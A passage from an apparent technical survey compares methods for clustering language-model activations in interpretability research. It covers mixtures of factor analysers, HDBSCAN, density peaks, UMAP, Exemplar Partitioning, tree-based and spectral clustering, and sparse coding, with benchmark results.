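3. Compute $x = \mu_k + W_k z + \varepsilon$, where $W_k$ is a matrix with ten columns and $\varepsilon$ is random noise.

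The columns of $W_k$, called loadings, are the directions in which activations vary within the region. The resulting covariance is

$$C_k = W_k W_k^{\top} + \Psi ,$$

where $\Psi$ is a diagonal matrix with the noise variance of each coordinate.

Suppose a component has a single loading of length 5 and a noise variance of 1. Its variance is 26 along the loading and 1 in every other direction. An activation 5 units from the mean along the loading is within one standard deviation, but an activation 5 units away at right angles to the loading is five standard deviations from the mean. K-means would treat the two alike. Rotating a component's ten loadings among themselves leaves the covariance unchanged, so individual loadings have no fixed meaning and only the space they span matters.

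*Deep Mixtures of Factor Analysers* (2012) points out that a mixture of factor analysers can approximate a curved surface with locally flat pieces. *Deep Mixture Models* (2026) describes a version in which each component has its own noise matrix. Shafran and colleagues use one noise matrix for all components, so all their regions have the same spread outside their ten directions. Regions of tightly packed brackets and loosely scattered nouns can therefore differ in spread in only a small part of Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, and the method keeps some of the k-means assumption about shape.

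Shafran and colleagues trained 12 mixtures, with 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 components, at two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They ran k-means on 4 million activations and used the centroids as the starting means. The starting weights were equal, the loadings were random, and the noise variances were 1. They then used gradient descent to adjust all these parameters together to raise the likelihood of 100 million activations from the Pile.

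Starting the mixture model from randomly chosen activations took slightly fewer steps than starting from k-means (26,136 against 28,008) but gave a worse fit. Starting from random vectors took 38,880 steps and often ended in a poor solution. A researcher who already has a k-means map can therefore use it as the starting point for a mixture model.

The mixture reconstructs an activation from the mean of its region plus a position along the ten loadings. At equal K, k-means had 1.3 to 1.5 times the squared error of the mixture. This comparison favours the mixture, which stores eleven vectors per region and describes each activation with ten numbers as well as a label. But the mixtures with 1,000 components matched or beat even k-means with 32,000 clusters at all four layers.

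### What the regions contain

Shafran and colleagues suggest that differences in normalisation and attention design may partly explain why Gemma-2-2B's regions narrowed to single tokens as K grew, while most of Llama-3.1-8B's stayed broad. They also pushed activations towards a region's mean, or along one of its loadings, and listed the tokens that became more likely as a result.

| Region | Mean | One loading | Another loading |
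|---|---|---|---|
| Film genres (Llama, broad) | thriller, horror, sitcom | fantasy, RPG, realms | detective, espionage, spy |
| "National" (Llama, narrow) | Association, Institute, Museum | League, Football, Hockey | Commission, Committee, Congress |
| "developing" (Gemma, narrow) | methodologies, rapidly, scalable | symptoms, leukemia, jaundice | countries, nations, continent |
| "secure" (Gemma, narrow) | safeguard, unlock, Secured | encrypted, ciphertext, passphrase | fastened, attaches, affixed |

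In the last two rows, the loadings separate different uses of one word. A k-means cluster for "secure" would not show whether a member was about encryption or fastening something.

Broad themes often extended over several regions. Shafran and colleagues give the example of separate regions for happiness and surprise within a larger neighbourhood of emotions. They used a language model to judge whether each of 670 regions, taken from the mixtures with 8,000 components, shared a theme with its three nearest regions. At least one of the three shared the theme in 61% of cases, and all three did in 20%. It is hard to say how strong this pattern is without comparable figures for randomly chosen regions.

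A language model labeled each region as narrow or broad after reading 25 contexts with a high likelihood under that region. On a test sample of 29 regions, it agreed perfectly with three human annotators. The model and the annotators could also answer that a region had no theme, but they rarely did, and Shafran and colleagues left that category out of their results. High-likelihood contexts come from the middle of a region, like the activations nearest a k-means centroid, so the rarity of that answer is little evidence that the region's other members share a theme.

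### The interpretability score

Shafran and colleagues also compared how much of an activation each method explains in terms people can understand. They used each method to break 50 activations from the Pile into parts, judged whether each part was interpretable, and divided the total length of the interpretable parts by the total length of all parts. This ratio averaged 0.96 for the mixture and 0.29 for sparse autoencoders.

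The two methods were tested very differently. The mixture splits each activation into only two parts, the mean of its region and the offset from that mean. For the offset, graduate students checked whether the activation's nearest neighbours within the region shared a concept that was weak or absent among the farthest members. A sparse autoencoder splits each activation into many features, and a language model compared each feature with a short description from Neuronpedia, a public database of features. A meaningful feature could fail this test because its description was poor or too narrow.

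Weighting by length may also have raised the mixture's scores. Every region's mean includes the large offset that all residual-stream activations share. If the mean has length 10 and the local offset has length 2, the score is at least 0.83 whenever the mean is interpretable, even though much of the mean's length may be common to all regions. The scores therefore support the claim that the mixture gives a short, readable account of an activation, but they don't show that it is three times as interpretable.

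### Localisation and steering

A method may describe an activation well but leave out the information the model uses. Shafran and colleagues therefore used the MIB benchmark, which tests whether a method can find and change the part of an activation that holds a particular variable. Three tasks concern the continent, language or country associated with an entity, and the fourth, MCQA, concerns the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. The table gives accuracy as a percentage. DBM and DAS are supervised methods, which use labelled examples to learn where the variable is located.

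| Model | Task | PCA | Sparse autoencoder | MFA | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | MCQA | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
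| Llama-3.1-8B | Country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MCQA | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The mixture beat the sparse autoencoders on every task, but it had an advantage because Shafran and colleagues trained new mixtures of 25 to 250 components on the benchmark's own training data and reported results from the best settings. They used DBM, which needs labels, to select the relevant means and loadings. The results show that regions can capture these variables, but not that a general map of 8,000 regions would separate them.

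In another experiment on Gemma-2-2B, Shafran and colleagues used only the mixture model's means. Accuracy on the continent, language and country tasks hardly changed, at 86%, 64% and 59%, but on the multiple-choice task it fell from 80% to 39%. The position of the correct option evidently varies within regions, so a region label loses much of that information. K-means provides only centroids, so it would probably miss such a variable too, even if its clusters looked clean.

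For steering, they moved the activation part of the way to a region's mean $\mu$:

$$x' = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\mu .$$

The model then continued the words "I think that", and a language model rated the text from 0 to 2 for fluency and for how well it expressed the region's concept. The median combined score was about twice that of sparse autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and about a third higher on Llama-3.1-8B, except at layer 8. Adding components did not consistently improve the scores. Prompting the model worked better than any of the unsupervised methods.

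*MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) provides an independent test. It steered the model with random points drawn from each method's representation of a concept, such as animals or countries. The score, also from 0 to 2, is higher when the text is fluent, relevant and mentions a wide range of animals or countries. On Gemma-3-1B, averaged over six concepts, MFA scored 1.40 and sparse autoencoders scored 0.99. Methods that fitted a subspace to examples of the concept scored 1.54 to 1.59.

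A baseline that scattered points equally in all directions around the concept's mean scored 1.39, so on this model a well-placed centre did about as well as a mixture with learned shapes. The baseline did much worse on the three larger models, so shape may matter more there. MFA was also inconsistent across models. For days of the week, it scored between 1.34 and 1.55 on three models but only 0.32 on Llama-3.1-8B, where sparse autoencoders scored 1.40. Appapogu and colleagues used only the region most associated with each concept, which may have been a poor choice if the days were spread over several regions.

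### Does this cure mixing?

Flexible shapes should prevent the mixing that occurs when k-means cuts across long groups or assigns the edge of a wide group to a narrow neighbour. They also reduce the number of clusters needed when activations combine several features. In the earlier example with ten colours, five languages and four grammatical roles, k-means needed 200 clusters to capture every distinction. A mixture model could capture the same distinctions with ten regions, one for each colour. Within each region, the languages differ along four directions and the roles along three, so ten loadings are more than enough.

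The region for red would still contain several languages and grammatical roles, but a researcher could read them from an activation's position within the region. French would have a separate direction in each of the ten regions, with nothing to link them, not even the responsibilities. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) explains that in a mixture, each activation comes from a single component, so responsibilities of 50% for two components mean that either could have produced the activation, not that it contains both features.

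The same flexibility can also hide a mixed cluster. In the invented cluster 137, the means of the three types (commas, "her" and opening brackets) differ in only two directions, so one component could stretch to cover all of them. The penalty for merging groups this way grows slowly with the distance between them. Merging two groups 100 standard deviations apart loses less than twice as much log-likelihood as merging two groups 25 apart. In k-means, the same fourfold increase in distance multiplies the inertia added by merging by 16.

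A region like this could pass two of Shafran and colleagues' tests. They labelled the two ends of each loading separately, so commas at one end and brackets at the other would count as two clear patterns. A comma would also pass the test for local offsets, because its nearest neighbours would be commas and the farthest members would not. Only a description of the whole region could reveal the problem, and the researchers based those descriptions on the region's most probable members.

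Kachko, Lapid and colleagues (2026), in *Through the LENS*, measured purity over all the activations assigned to each region. They fitted mixtures with 8,192 components to two models that process both images and text, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. They called a region mixed if neither images nor text made up at least 80% of its members. Between 0% and 5.7% of regions were mixed, depending on the model and layer. This test is coarse, since a region that is entirely text can still combine unrelated topics. A mixed region can also be coherent. One in LLaVA joined pictures of rockets with text about space launches.

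The missing comparison would be fairly easy to make because training starts from k-means centroids. A researcher could save the original clusters, train the mixture, and assign new activations with both. They could then run the intruder and description tests on random members of each cluster and of the region that started from its centroid, to see whether training had made the groups purer. The comparison would be worth making on Pythia-70M or GPT-2 small, since the smallest model in these studies has about a billion parameters. For Pythia-70M, a mixture with 1,000 components needs only 5.6 million numbers.

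### Choices and inputs that remain difficult

A mixture model still requires choosing K, as well as the number of loadings. Shafran and colleagues chose ten loadings as a compromise between capturing the main variation and limiting the compute needed for training. If a region has more than ten important directions, the model has to treat the rest as noise. It may also use spare loadings to fit unrelated content in regions with fewer than ten.

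Rare inputs also remain a problem. Shafran and colleagues warn that an activation unlike the training data may be assigned to the nearest region even if no region fits it well. That region's responsibility for the activation can be close to 100%, because responsibilities are relative. A component that gives the activation a very low density still gets almost all the responsibility if the other components give it a much lower one. Unlike k-means, a mixture also gives the overall density $p(x)$, which would be very low for such an activation. A researcher could leave activations below a density cutoff unlabelled, using ordinary held-out text to set the cutoff.

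## Do density, distance-threshold and tree methods separate mixed clusters?

Some of these methods can separate groups that k-means merges, because they follow gaps in the data or limit the width of a cluster. But each can also produce mixed clusters or leave some activations unassigned. Few researchers have compared them with k-means on language models, and the most direct comparison of cluster purity favoured k-means.

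### HDBSCAN

HDBSCAN groups points that are packed closely together and treats sparse areas as boundaries. *Are Economists Open to AI?* (2026), which sorts academic publications by topic, describes three steps:

1. For each point $x_i$, find the core distance $c_i$, which is the distance to its $m$-th nearest neighbour.
2. Replace the distance between every two points with their mutual reachability distance, $\max\{c_i,\, c_j,\, \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert\}$.
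3. Join all the points with the set of links that has the smallest total length. Then remove links from longest to shortest, and keep the groups that hold together over a wide range of densities.

In the five-point example of Lloyd's algorithm, D and E are 2 apart, but each one's second-nearest neighbour is C, 6.08 away. With $m$ set to 2, HDBSCAN treats D and E as 6.08 apart. Increasing distances this way makes it harder for a few stray points to link two dense groups. The researcher sets $m$ and the minimum cluster size, but not K. Points outside every lasting group stay unlabelled.

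The rule avoids some of the mixing that k-means causes. In an earlier example, k-means split a group of 10,000 points lying between 0 and 4 in half and merged two groups of 100 points at 20 and 30. HDBSCAN would link the large group to the nearer small one across a gap of 16, and the two small groups across a gap of 10. All other links would be tiny, so removing these two would leave the three true groups. HDBSCAN would also separate the two parallel strips that k-means cut in half, because neighbours within a strip are 0.02 apart and the strips are 4 apart.

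HDBSCAN can still produce mixed clusters if the minimum cluster size is too large. With a minimum of 150 members, two groups of 100 are each too small to form a cluster, but together they are large enough, so HDBSCAN returns them as one. A chain of close neighbours can also join unrelated content. For example, French legal prose could connect French fiction to English legal prose, even though those two have no feature in common.

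*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) shows how much HDBSCAN's settings affect the number of clusters it finds. It ran HDBSCAN 11,760 times on text embeddings for 12 topics, varying both $m$ and the smallest cluster size. The median number of clusters per topic stayed at eight or more when the smallest size was 15 or less, but fell as low as 3.5 with other settings.

On language models, the main drawback is low coverage. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* clustered 25,000 sentence averages, reduced to 100 principal components, with both HDBSCAN and k-means. HDBSCAN's clusters were better separated locally, but it left out 77.1% of the sentences, so the researchers used k-means for the main analysis. It is reasonable to leave activations unlabelled when they fit no cluster, but clusters that cover less than a quarter of the text give a poor overview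 of a model.

*DUNE* (2026) applies HDBSCAN to single neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts, a problem similar to mixed clusters. For each input that activates such a neuron, it records how much each unit in the previous layer contributed, then clusters these records. The reasoning is that different concepts should produce different patterns of contributions. A researcher could try the same method on a mixed cluster whose members are hard to separate by their activations alone.

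### Why density is hard to estimate

A common estimate of the density around an activation uses the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour:

$$\rho_i = \frac{k}{n V_i} ,$$

where $n$ is the number of activations and $V_i$ is the volume of a ball that reaches that neighbour. The volume grows as the radius to the power of the dimension. A radius 1% larger therefore lowers the estimate by a factor of 1.2 in 20 dimensions and 163 in 512.

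The ball also stops being local in high dimensions. Suppose a million points fill a cube evenly. A smaller cube that holds 16 of them has sides 0.4% as long as the full cube's in 2 dimensions, 58% in 20, and 98% in 512. A density estimate in 512 dimensions would then average over nearly the full width of the data in every dimension and miss any narrow peak.

The low intrinsic dimension of activations helps density methods, but it may still be near the limit of what they can handle. Earlier tests suggest that density estimates are reliable up to about 15 to 20 dimensions, depending on the data, and Mabrok's estimates of intrinsic dimension peaked at 19 to 22. Those estimates rose through the early layers and fell towards the output, so density methods may work better in layers further from the peak.

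### Density peaks

Doimo, Serra and colleagues applied density-peak clustering to models with 7 to 70 billion parameters in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2024). The algorithm estimates the intrinsic dimension, then uses it to compute the density at each point from that point's 16 nearest neighbours. A point is a peak if it is denser than all its neighbours and is not a neighbour of any denser point. Every other point takes the label of its nearest neighbour of higher density.

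Random variation produces false peaks, so the algorithm compares each peak with the saddle, the densest point on the border between the peak's cluster and another cluster. If the peak is not significantly denser than the saddle, the two clusters merge. The researcher sets the significance level instead of K.

Doimo and colleagues clustered the activations at the last token of 9,181 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. With five worked examples before each question, the clusters in Llama 3 8B matched the subjects with an adjusted Rand index of 0.82. In 75 of the 77 clusters at layer 4, more than 80% of the questions came from one subject. Without examples, the index stayed below 0.27, and some large clusters contained many subjects. Those clusters remained largely mixed even when the researchers kept every local density peak.

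The high score may partly reflect repeated text. The worked examples came from a set with only five per subject, so all the five-example prompts on a subject probably contained the same five, in varying order. Grouping prompts by these shared examples would also group them by subject. The result without examples is a better guide to ordinary text, and it suggests that using density peaks does not prevent mixed clusters when the model has not separated the content.

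Here too, whether a cluster looks mixed depends on the choice of label. In the later layers of a version of Llama 3 8B trained further on such questions, a few large clusters held most of the data, and over 90% of their members shared the same answer letter. These clusters would look mixed if their members were labelled by subject instead of by answer.

The method can also find only one group. In *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025), the activations of several image-recognition networks had a single density peak through most of the layers and developed additional peaks only near the end.

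### UMAP before clustering

Many researchers run UMAP before HDBSCAN because density is easier to estimate in a few dimensions. UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbours, then places the points in a few dimensions so that linked points are close together. *Investigating Thematic Patterns and User Preferences in LLM Interactions using BERTopic* (2025) runs both to find topics in conversations with language models. It sets the minimum cluster size well above the default to avoid splitting topics into fragments.

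The new arrangement can contain groups that the original data did not. Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, found that UMAP and its relative t-SNE can pull overlapping groups apart and break continuous data into small false clusters. When they ran t-SNE on 500 points drawn from two overlapping normal distributions, one setting pushed points from the overlap to the edge of one group or the other, and another broke the data into many pieces. An activation halfway between two kinds of content could therefore look like a clear member of one.

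UMAP can also fail on points that are nearly equally far apart. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) compares UMAP plots of real single-cell data and of an artificial set of such points, and the two look much the same. Tiny changes to nearly equidistant points also changed the plot drastically. Leftover activations at right angles to each other would be close to this case, so any clusters UMAP shows among them are especially suspect.

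Other results support this. In *Understanding and Improving UMAP with Geometric and Topological Priors* (2026), UMAP tore a rolled-up sheet into disconnected pieces and collapsed the structure of a knotted curve. Such a collapse could put separate content in one cluster. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) ran UMAP twice with the same settings, and only one run split a class in two.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection via Channelwise Feature Aggregation in Neural Network-Based Receivers* (2025) clustered the activations of a radio-receiver network with and without UMAP. Clustering with UMAP produced 1,176 clusters with no clear physical meaning, while clustering without it produced 139 that covered fewer samples but were easier to interpret.

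A researcher who uses UMAP should therefore repeat it with several random seeds and cluster the same activations without it, perhaps after PCA. A group that appears only after UMAP needs separate evidence, such as a gap between its members and neighbouring points in the original space.

### Exemplar Partitioning: a distance instead of K

Rumbelow's Exemplar Partitioning limits how far a member can be from its cluster's reference point. It centres and normalises the activations, then measures cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity). The researcher chooses a percentile $p$, and the method sets this limit, the threshold $\theta$, to that percentile of the distances between sampled activations. At $p = 1$, about 1% of random pairs are closer than $\theta$.

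The method then reads the activations one after another, in batches:

1. Find the nearest exemplar, a stored activation that represents a region.
2. If it is within $\theta$, add the new activation to that region. Otherwise, make the new activation the exemplar of a new region.
3. Stop when a full batch, usually 16,384 activations, creates no new region.

Exemplars never move, which prevents the huge regions that formed when Rumbelow used running means.

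This rule does not depend on how many points a group has. On the line with groups between 0 and 4, at 20 and at 30, a threshold of 5 produces those three groups. A threshold of 12 merges the groups at 20 and 30, and a threshold of 1 splits the group between 0 and 4. Rare content gets its own region if it is far enough from everything else, but a single threshold has to suit both narrow and broad groups.

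A region can still be mixed. If $\theta$ were 0.3, members could be up to 46 degrees from the exemplar (a cosine similarity of 0.7), so two members on opposite sides of it could be at right angles to each other. After construction, the method also assigns every new activation to the nearest exemplar, even if the distance between them exceeds $\theta$. A researcher could leave such activations unlabelled instead.

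The number of regions depends on the text as well as the threshold. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, with the threshold set on the Pile and $p$ at 8, Rumbelow found 89 regions in chat transcripts, 54 in maths problems and 42 in code. The method can also stop before it reaches rare content. With $p$ at 10, the layer-12 build on the Pile ended after 344,064 activations, so a topic that accounts for one activation in a million had a 29% chance of appearing.

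#### Concept detection

Rumbelow tested the regions on AxBench, a benchmark of 500 concepts such as "references to debugging processes and tools". Each concept has 144 training texts and 72 test texts, half of which contain the concept. Rumbelow used the training texts to select the best region for each concept. A text's score was the highest cosine similarity between any of its tokens and that region's exemplar or mean.

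The table gives the average AUROC at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B-it, the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen text with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen text without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Percentile $p$ | Regions | Using region means | Using exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 226 | 0.889 | 0.866 |
| 4 | 686 | 0.919 | 0.864 |
| 2 | 2,037 | 0.915 | 0.842 |
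| 1 | 5,796 | 0.937 | 0.832 |
| 0.5 | 18,674 | 0.930 | 0.914 |

Using more regions improved the results up to a point. A fixed activation, or exemplar, is useful for building a region, but the mean of the region's activations always described it better. The comparison uses the benchmark's published scores.

| Method | Use of concept labels | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ReFT-r1, a trained intervention | To fit it | 0.965 |
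| Difference of means, or linear probe | To fit a direction | 0.946 |
| Exemplar Partitioning, best setting | To select a region | 0.937 |
| Word counts | To fit a classifier | 0.931 |
| Asking a language model | In the prompt | 0.921 |
| Sparse autoencoder, best feature | To select a feature | 0.911 |
| Sparse autoencoder, preassigned feature | None | 0.755 |

The fairest comparison is with the sparse autoencoder whose best feature was selected using labels in the same way. Exemplar Partitioning beat it by 0.026, although the concepts came from descriptions of sparse autoencoder features and the autoencoder had about 16,000 candidate features. Exemplar Partitioning needed only 3.6 million activations, compared with 4 billion to train the autoencoder.

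These scores give little evidence about mixed clusters. The detector measures similarity to one region's mean, so it can work well even if many of the region's members are unrelated to the concept. Word counts scored only 0.006 lower, which suggests that vocabulary was enough to detect most of the concepts. The evaluation also had no k-means baseline. K-means centroids are averages of nearby activations too, and they might score as well.

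In a second test, Rumbelow trained classifiers at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B to predict text attributes, such as topic or programming language, from the share of a text's tokens in each region. They reached 82% of the accuracy of classifiers trained on the full activations with 203 regions, and 90.5% with 20,295 regions. If half the texts had each attribute, guessing would score 50%, and the region-based classifiers would have achieved about 62% and 80% of the full-activation classifiers' improvement over guessing.

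#### Order and stability

The order of the activations affects the regions. Suppose the points 0, 3 and 7 arrive in that order and the threshold is 4.5. The point 0 becomes an exemplar, 3 joins it, and 7 starts a second region. If 3 arrives first, 0 and 7 join it. When 0 and 7 have unrelated content, the order alone determines whether the method creates a mixed region.

Rumbelow built maps of Gemma-2-2B's layer 12 with five different orders at each of three percentiles and matched the regions between them by their means. A score from a single map predicted which regions would recur:

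$$D_i = \log_{10}\bigl(|C_i|\, h_i^2\bigr) ,$$

where $|C_i|$ is the number of members and $h_i$ is their coherence, the length of the average of their normalised activations. Coherence is 1 if all members point the same way. The rank correlation between this score and stability was about 0.68. Matched regions in the top fifth had an average cosine similarity of 0.80 to 0.83, compared with 0.59 to 0.62 in the bottom fifth.

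A stable region can still be mixed. A region with 100 members and a coherence of 0.9 scores 1.9, while one with 10,000 members and a coherence of 0.2 scores 2.6. The larger region would rank as more stable even though its members point in many directions, so researchers looking for mixed regions should examine coherence separately.

### Building a tree from the bottom up

Agglomerative clustering starts with every activation in its own cluster and repeatedly merges two clusters until only one remains. Cutting the resulting tree at any height gives a set of clusters. *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (2022) cut the tree into 1,000 clusters to avoid both very large clusters and many tiny ones. *To Word Senses and Beyond* (2024) used a distance threshold instead, so the number of clusters varied.

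The effect on mixing depends on the merging rule. A common choice, Ward's criterion, merges the pair that raises the inertia least, so it has the same bias as k-means. In the example with three groups on a line, suppose four clusters remain, two of them halves of the large group. Merging the halves would add 10,000 to the inertia, while merging the groups at 20 and 30 would add 5,000, so Ward's criterion merges the two small groups, as k-means did. A rule based on the shortest gap between clusters would rejoin the halves, but like HDBSCAN, it can merge separate groups that are linked by a chain of neighbouring points.

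The tree preserves the earlier stage, so a researcher who finds a mixed cluster can look one level down without cutting the rest of the tree any lower.

*Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models* (Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani, 2024) compared this method with k-means on BERT. It also tested a version of this method that first condensed the data with leader clustering, the older method on which Exemplar Partitioning is based. All three produced 600 clusters. The table gives the percentage of final-layer clusters in which at least 95% of the words belong to one category.

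| Labels | Agglomerative, sample | K-means, same sample | Leader, then agglomerative, all data | K-means, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 47.8 | 60.2 | 62.0 | 68.3 |
| Grammatical category | 67.2 | 70.5 | 73.5 | 76.8 |
| Semantic category | 46.8 | 58.8 | 58.2 | 68.0 |

The samples had 222,000 to 245,000 words, and the full sets had about 800,000 to 920,000. K-means produced more clean clusters in every row, although leader clustering did better on grammatical categories in the two layers below. Hawasly and colleagues had fine-tuned BERT on each set of labels, which makes the categories easier to separate. In an ordinary Llama-2-7B, only 27.5% of k-means clusters at layer 20 met the standard for parts of speech, and the researchers did not test the other methods there.

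*Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026) gives more favourable evidence for agglomerative clustering. It compared agglomerative clustering with k-means on the last layers of Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-3B, using three text-classification tasks for each model. Language-model judges ranked the agglomerative clusters above the k-means clusters in four of the six cases. But the judges rated how well a cluster's content matched the model's answer, not whether its members belonged together.

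Agglomerative clustering is impractical for a large map because it usually needs the distance between every pair of activations. For a million activations, the distances would fill about 2 TB. In Yu and colleagues' tests, the method took about 3.5 hours for 100,000 activations, used 229 GB of memory for 200,000, and failed on larger sets. K-means clustered 500,000 in about 7 minutes with 17.5 GB, though on faster hardware.

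### Splitting from the top down

Repeated two-way clustering starts with all the points in one cluster, splits it using k-means with K = 2, then splits the parts the same way. It takes little compute and produces a tree like the one in Motio. But if an early split divides a group, later splits cannot rejoin the halves.

The order of the splits also matters. If the researcher always splits the cluster with the highest inertia, the first split in the example on a line separates the large group from the two small ones, the second halves the large group, and only the third separates the small groups. Splitting the cluster with the most mixed content instead would separate the small groups at the second split.

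#### Re-clustering only the mixed cluster

A researcher can apply that idea to a finished k-means map by re-clustering the members of one mixed cluster. In the invented cluster 137, all the new centroids would go to its 2,000 members, and none to commas elsewhere in the text.

Subtracting the cluster's own mean first helps methods that compare angles. In the earlier example with colours, languages and grammatical roles, a cluster for red contains five languages. Two of its activations with the same language but different roles have a cosine similarity of 0.97, and two with different languages but the same role have 0.87. Subtracting the mean changes these similarities to 0.75 and −0.01, so the shared colour no longer obscures the difference in language.

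A small cluster also makes it practical to use methods that need more computation, such as agglomerative clustering and HDBSCAN. Two thousand activations have about two million pairs, whose distances take up only 8 MB. HDBSCAN may be the better choice for leftover activations, because it can leave them unlabelled, while k-means would divide them into more mixed clusters.

The original boundary may have cut through a group, leaving some related activations in neighbouring clusters. The researcher can replace the mixed cluster's centroid with the new centroids and reassign every activation once. Running Lloyd's algorithm to convergence might merge the rare groups again. The new clusters also need testing on fresh text, because any cluster can be split into parts that look slightly different.

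### Spectral clustering

Spectral clustering works from links between neighbours instead of distances to a centre. The researcher builds a table $W$ of similarities, often keeping only each activation's nearest neighbours, and computes

$$L = G - W ,$$

where $G$ is a diagonal matrix that holds the sum of each row of $W$. The eigenvectors of $L$ with the K smallest eigenvalues give each activation K new coordinates, and k-means then clusters the activations by these coordinates.

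If the links form K separate networks, exactly K eigenvalues are zero, and all members of a network have the same new coordinates. The two parallel strips would then shrink to two points, which k-means can easily separate. With a few links between groups, the K smallest eigenvalues are small but not all zero, and a large jump after them suggests the number of clusters. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* used this jump as one way to count clusters.

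A full pairwise table for a million activations has a trillion entries, or about 4 TB. Keeping 15 neighbours per activation reduces it to 15 million entries, but finding those neighbours takes a lot of computation. The eigenvectors alone would take up another 16 GB with K at 4,096. The full table for the 2,000 members of a single mixed cluster takes up only 16 MB.

### The methods compared

| Method | Set in advance | Outliers | Cost for $n$ activations | Evidence on language models |
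|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | K | Join the nearest centroid | $nK$ distances per pass | More clean clusters than agglomerative in fine-tuned BERT |
| HDBSCAN | Smallest cluster size, $m$ | Can stay unlabelled | Up to $n^2$ distances | Left out 77.1% of sentences in gpt-oss-20b |
| Density peaks | Neighbours, significance level | Join a denser neighbour, but can be marked unreliable | Up to $n^2$ distances | Clean by subject in Llama 3 8B with worked examples, mixed without |
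| Exemplar Partitioning | Distance percentile | Start new regions during construction | About one pass of k-means | 0.937 on concept detection in Gemma-2-2B-it, purity untested |
| Agglomerative | Merging rule, K or a distance | Often form tiny clusters | $n^2$ distances and memory | Fewer clean clusters in BERT, mixed results in larger models |
| Repeated two-way k-means | When to stop | Join one side of each split | $2n$ distances per pass at each level | Coherent cluster centres in Qwen2.5-7B |
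| Re-clustering one cluster | Which cluster, plus the chosen method's settings | Depends on the method | Very low | No direct test |
| Spectral | K, similarity rule | Can form tiny groups | Up to $n^2$ similarities, plus eigenvectors | No direct test on activations |

A fair comparison of purity must account for the activations a method leaves unlabeled. If HDBSCAN labels only the densest quarter of the activations, its clusters should be purer than k-means clusters of the whole collection, even if its boundaries are no better. The comparison should therefore also include the purity of the k-means clusters on that same quarter, with a similar number of clusters.

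## What if an activation belongs to several groups at once?

K-means puts each activation into only one cluster, even if the activation has several features. Sparse coding describes each activation as a sum of a few elements from a shared list, called a dictionary. K-means is the most restricted form of sparse coding, and sparse autoencoders are a much looser one. Sparse autoencoders explain more variance than k-means and can give an activation several labels, but their features depend on the dictionary size and the random seed, much as clusters do.

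### K-means as sparse coding

Suppose the K centroids are the columns of a matrix $D$, and every activation $x_i$ has a list $z_i$ of K coefficients. Both methods minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert x_i - D z_i \rVert^2 .$$

In k-means, $z_i$ has a 1 in the position of the activation's cluster and zeros everywhere else, so $D z_i$ is the cluster's centroid and the sum is the inertia. *K-SVD* (Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein, 2006) therefore describes clustering as an extreme case of sparse coding, in which each data point uses one element with a coefficient of exactly 1.

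With this restriction, finding the coefficients only requires finding the nearest centroid. *Learning to compress and search visual data in large-scale systems* (2019) points out that this case is easy to solve exactly, while the general problem is NP-hard. A dictionary of 16,384 elements contains about 134 million pairs and 733 billion triples, so trying every combination is impractical.

One way to loosen k-means is to let the coefficient vary. In an earlier example, ordinary k-means separated the points (3, 0) and (30, 0). With a free coefficient, they can both be represented as multiples of the element (1, 0), and the coefficients 3 and 30 preserve the difference in strength that spherical k-means discards. *Local Identification of Overcomplete Dictionaries* (2014) describes signed k-means, which also allows negative coefficients. This method can assign activations that point in opposite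 directions to the same element, so researchers should read the members with positive and negative coefficients separately.

K-SVD also allows several elements per activation, up to a limit $s$. It starts with a provisional dictionary and alternates between two steps:

1. Keep the dictionary fixed and find up to $s$ elements for each activation. A typical method adds one element at a time, choosing whichever best matches the part of the activation that is still unexplained.
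2. Update the elements one by one. For each element, take the activations that use it, subtract the contributions of all their other elements, and find the single direction that best fits what remains. That direction replaces the element, and the activations' coefficients for it change at the same time.

The method is named after the singular value decomposition that finds the best-fitting direction. If every activation uses only one element, with a coefficient of 1, there is nothing to subtract, and the best replacement for an element is the mean of the activations that use it. The two steps are then the same as those of Lloyd's algorithm.

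### Thirty directions instead of a thousand clusters

Suppose each activation has three independent properties, such as topic, language and grammatical role, and each property has 10 equally common values. Each of the 30 values has its own unit vector, all at right angles to one another, and an activation is the sum of the vectors for its three values.

As in the earlier example with colours, k-means needs a cluster for every combination to reproduce these activations exactly, which is 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 clusters. Sparse coding needs only the 30 directions, and represents each activation by combining three of them.

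| Method | Clusters or directions | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| K-means, divided by one property | 10 | 33% |
| K-means, also divided into three groups of values of a second property | 30 | 41% |
| K-means, divided by two properties | 100 | 67% |
| K-means, divided by all three | 1,000 | 100% |
| Sparse coding | 30 | 100% |

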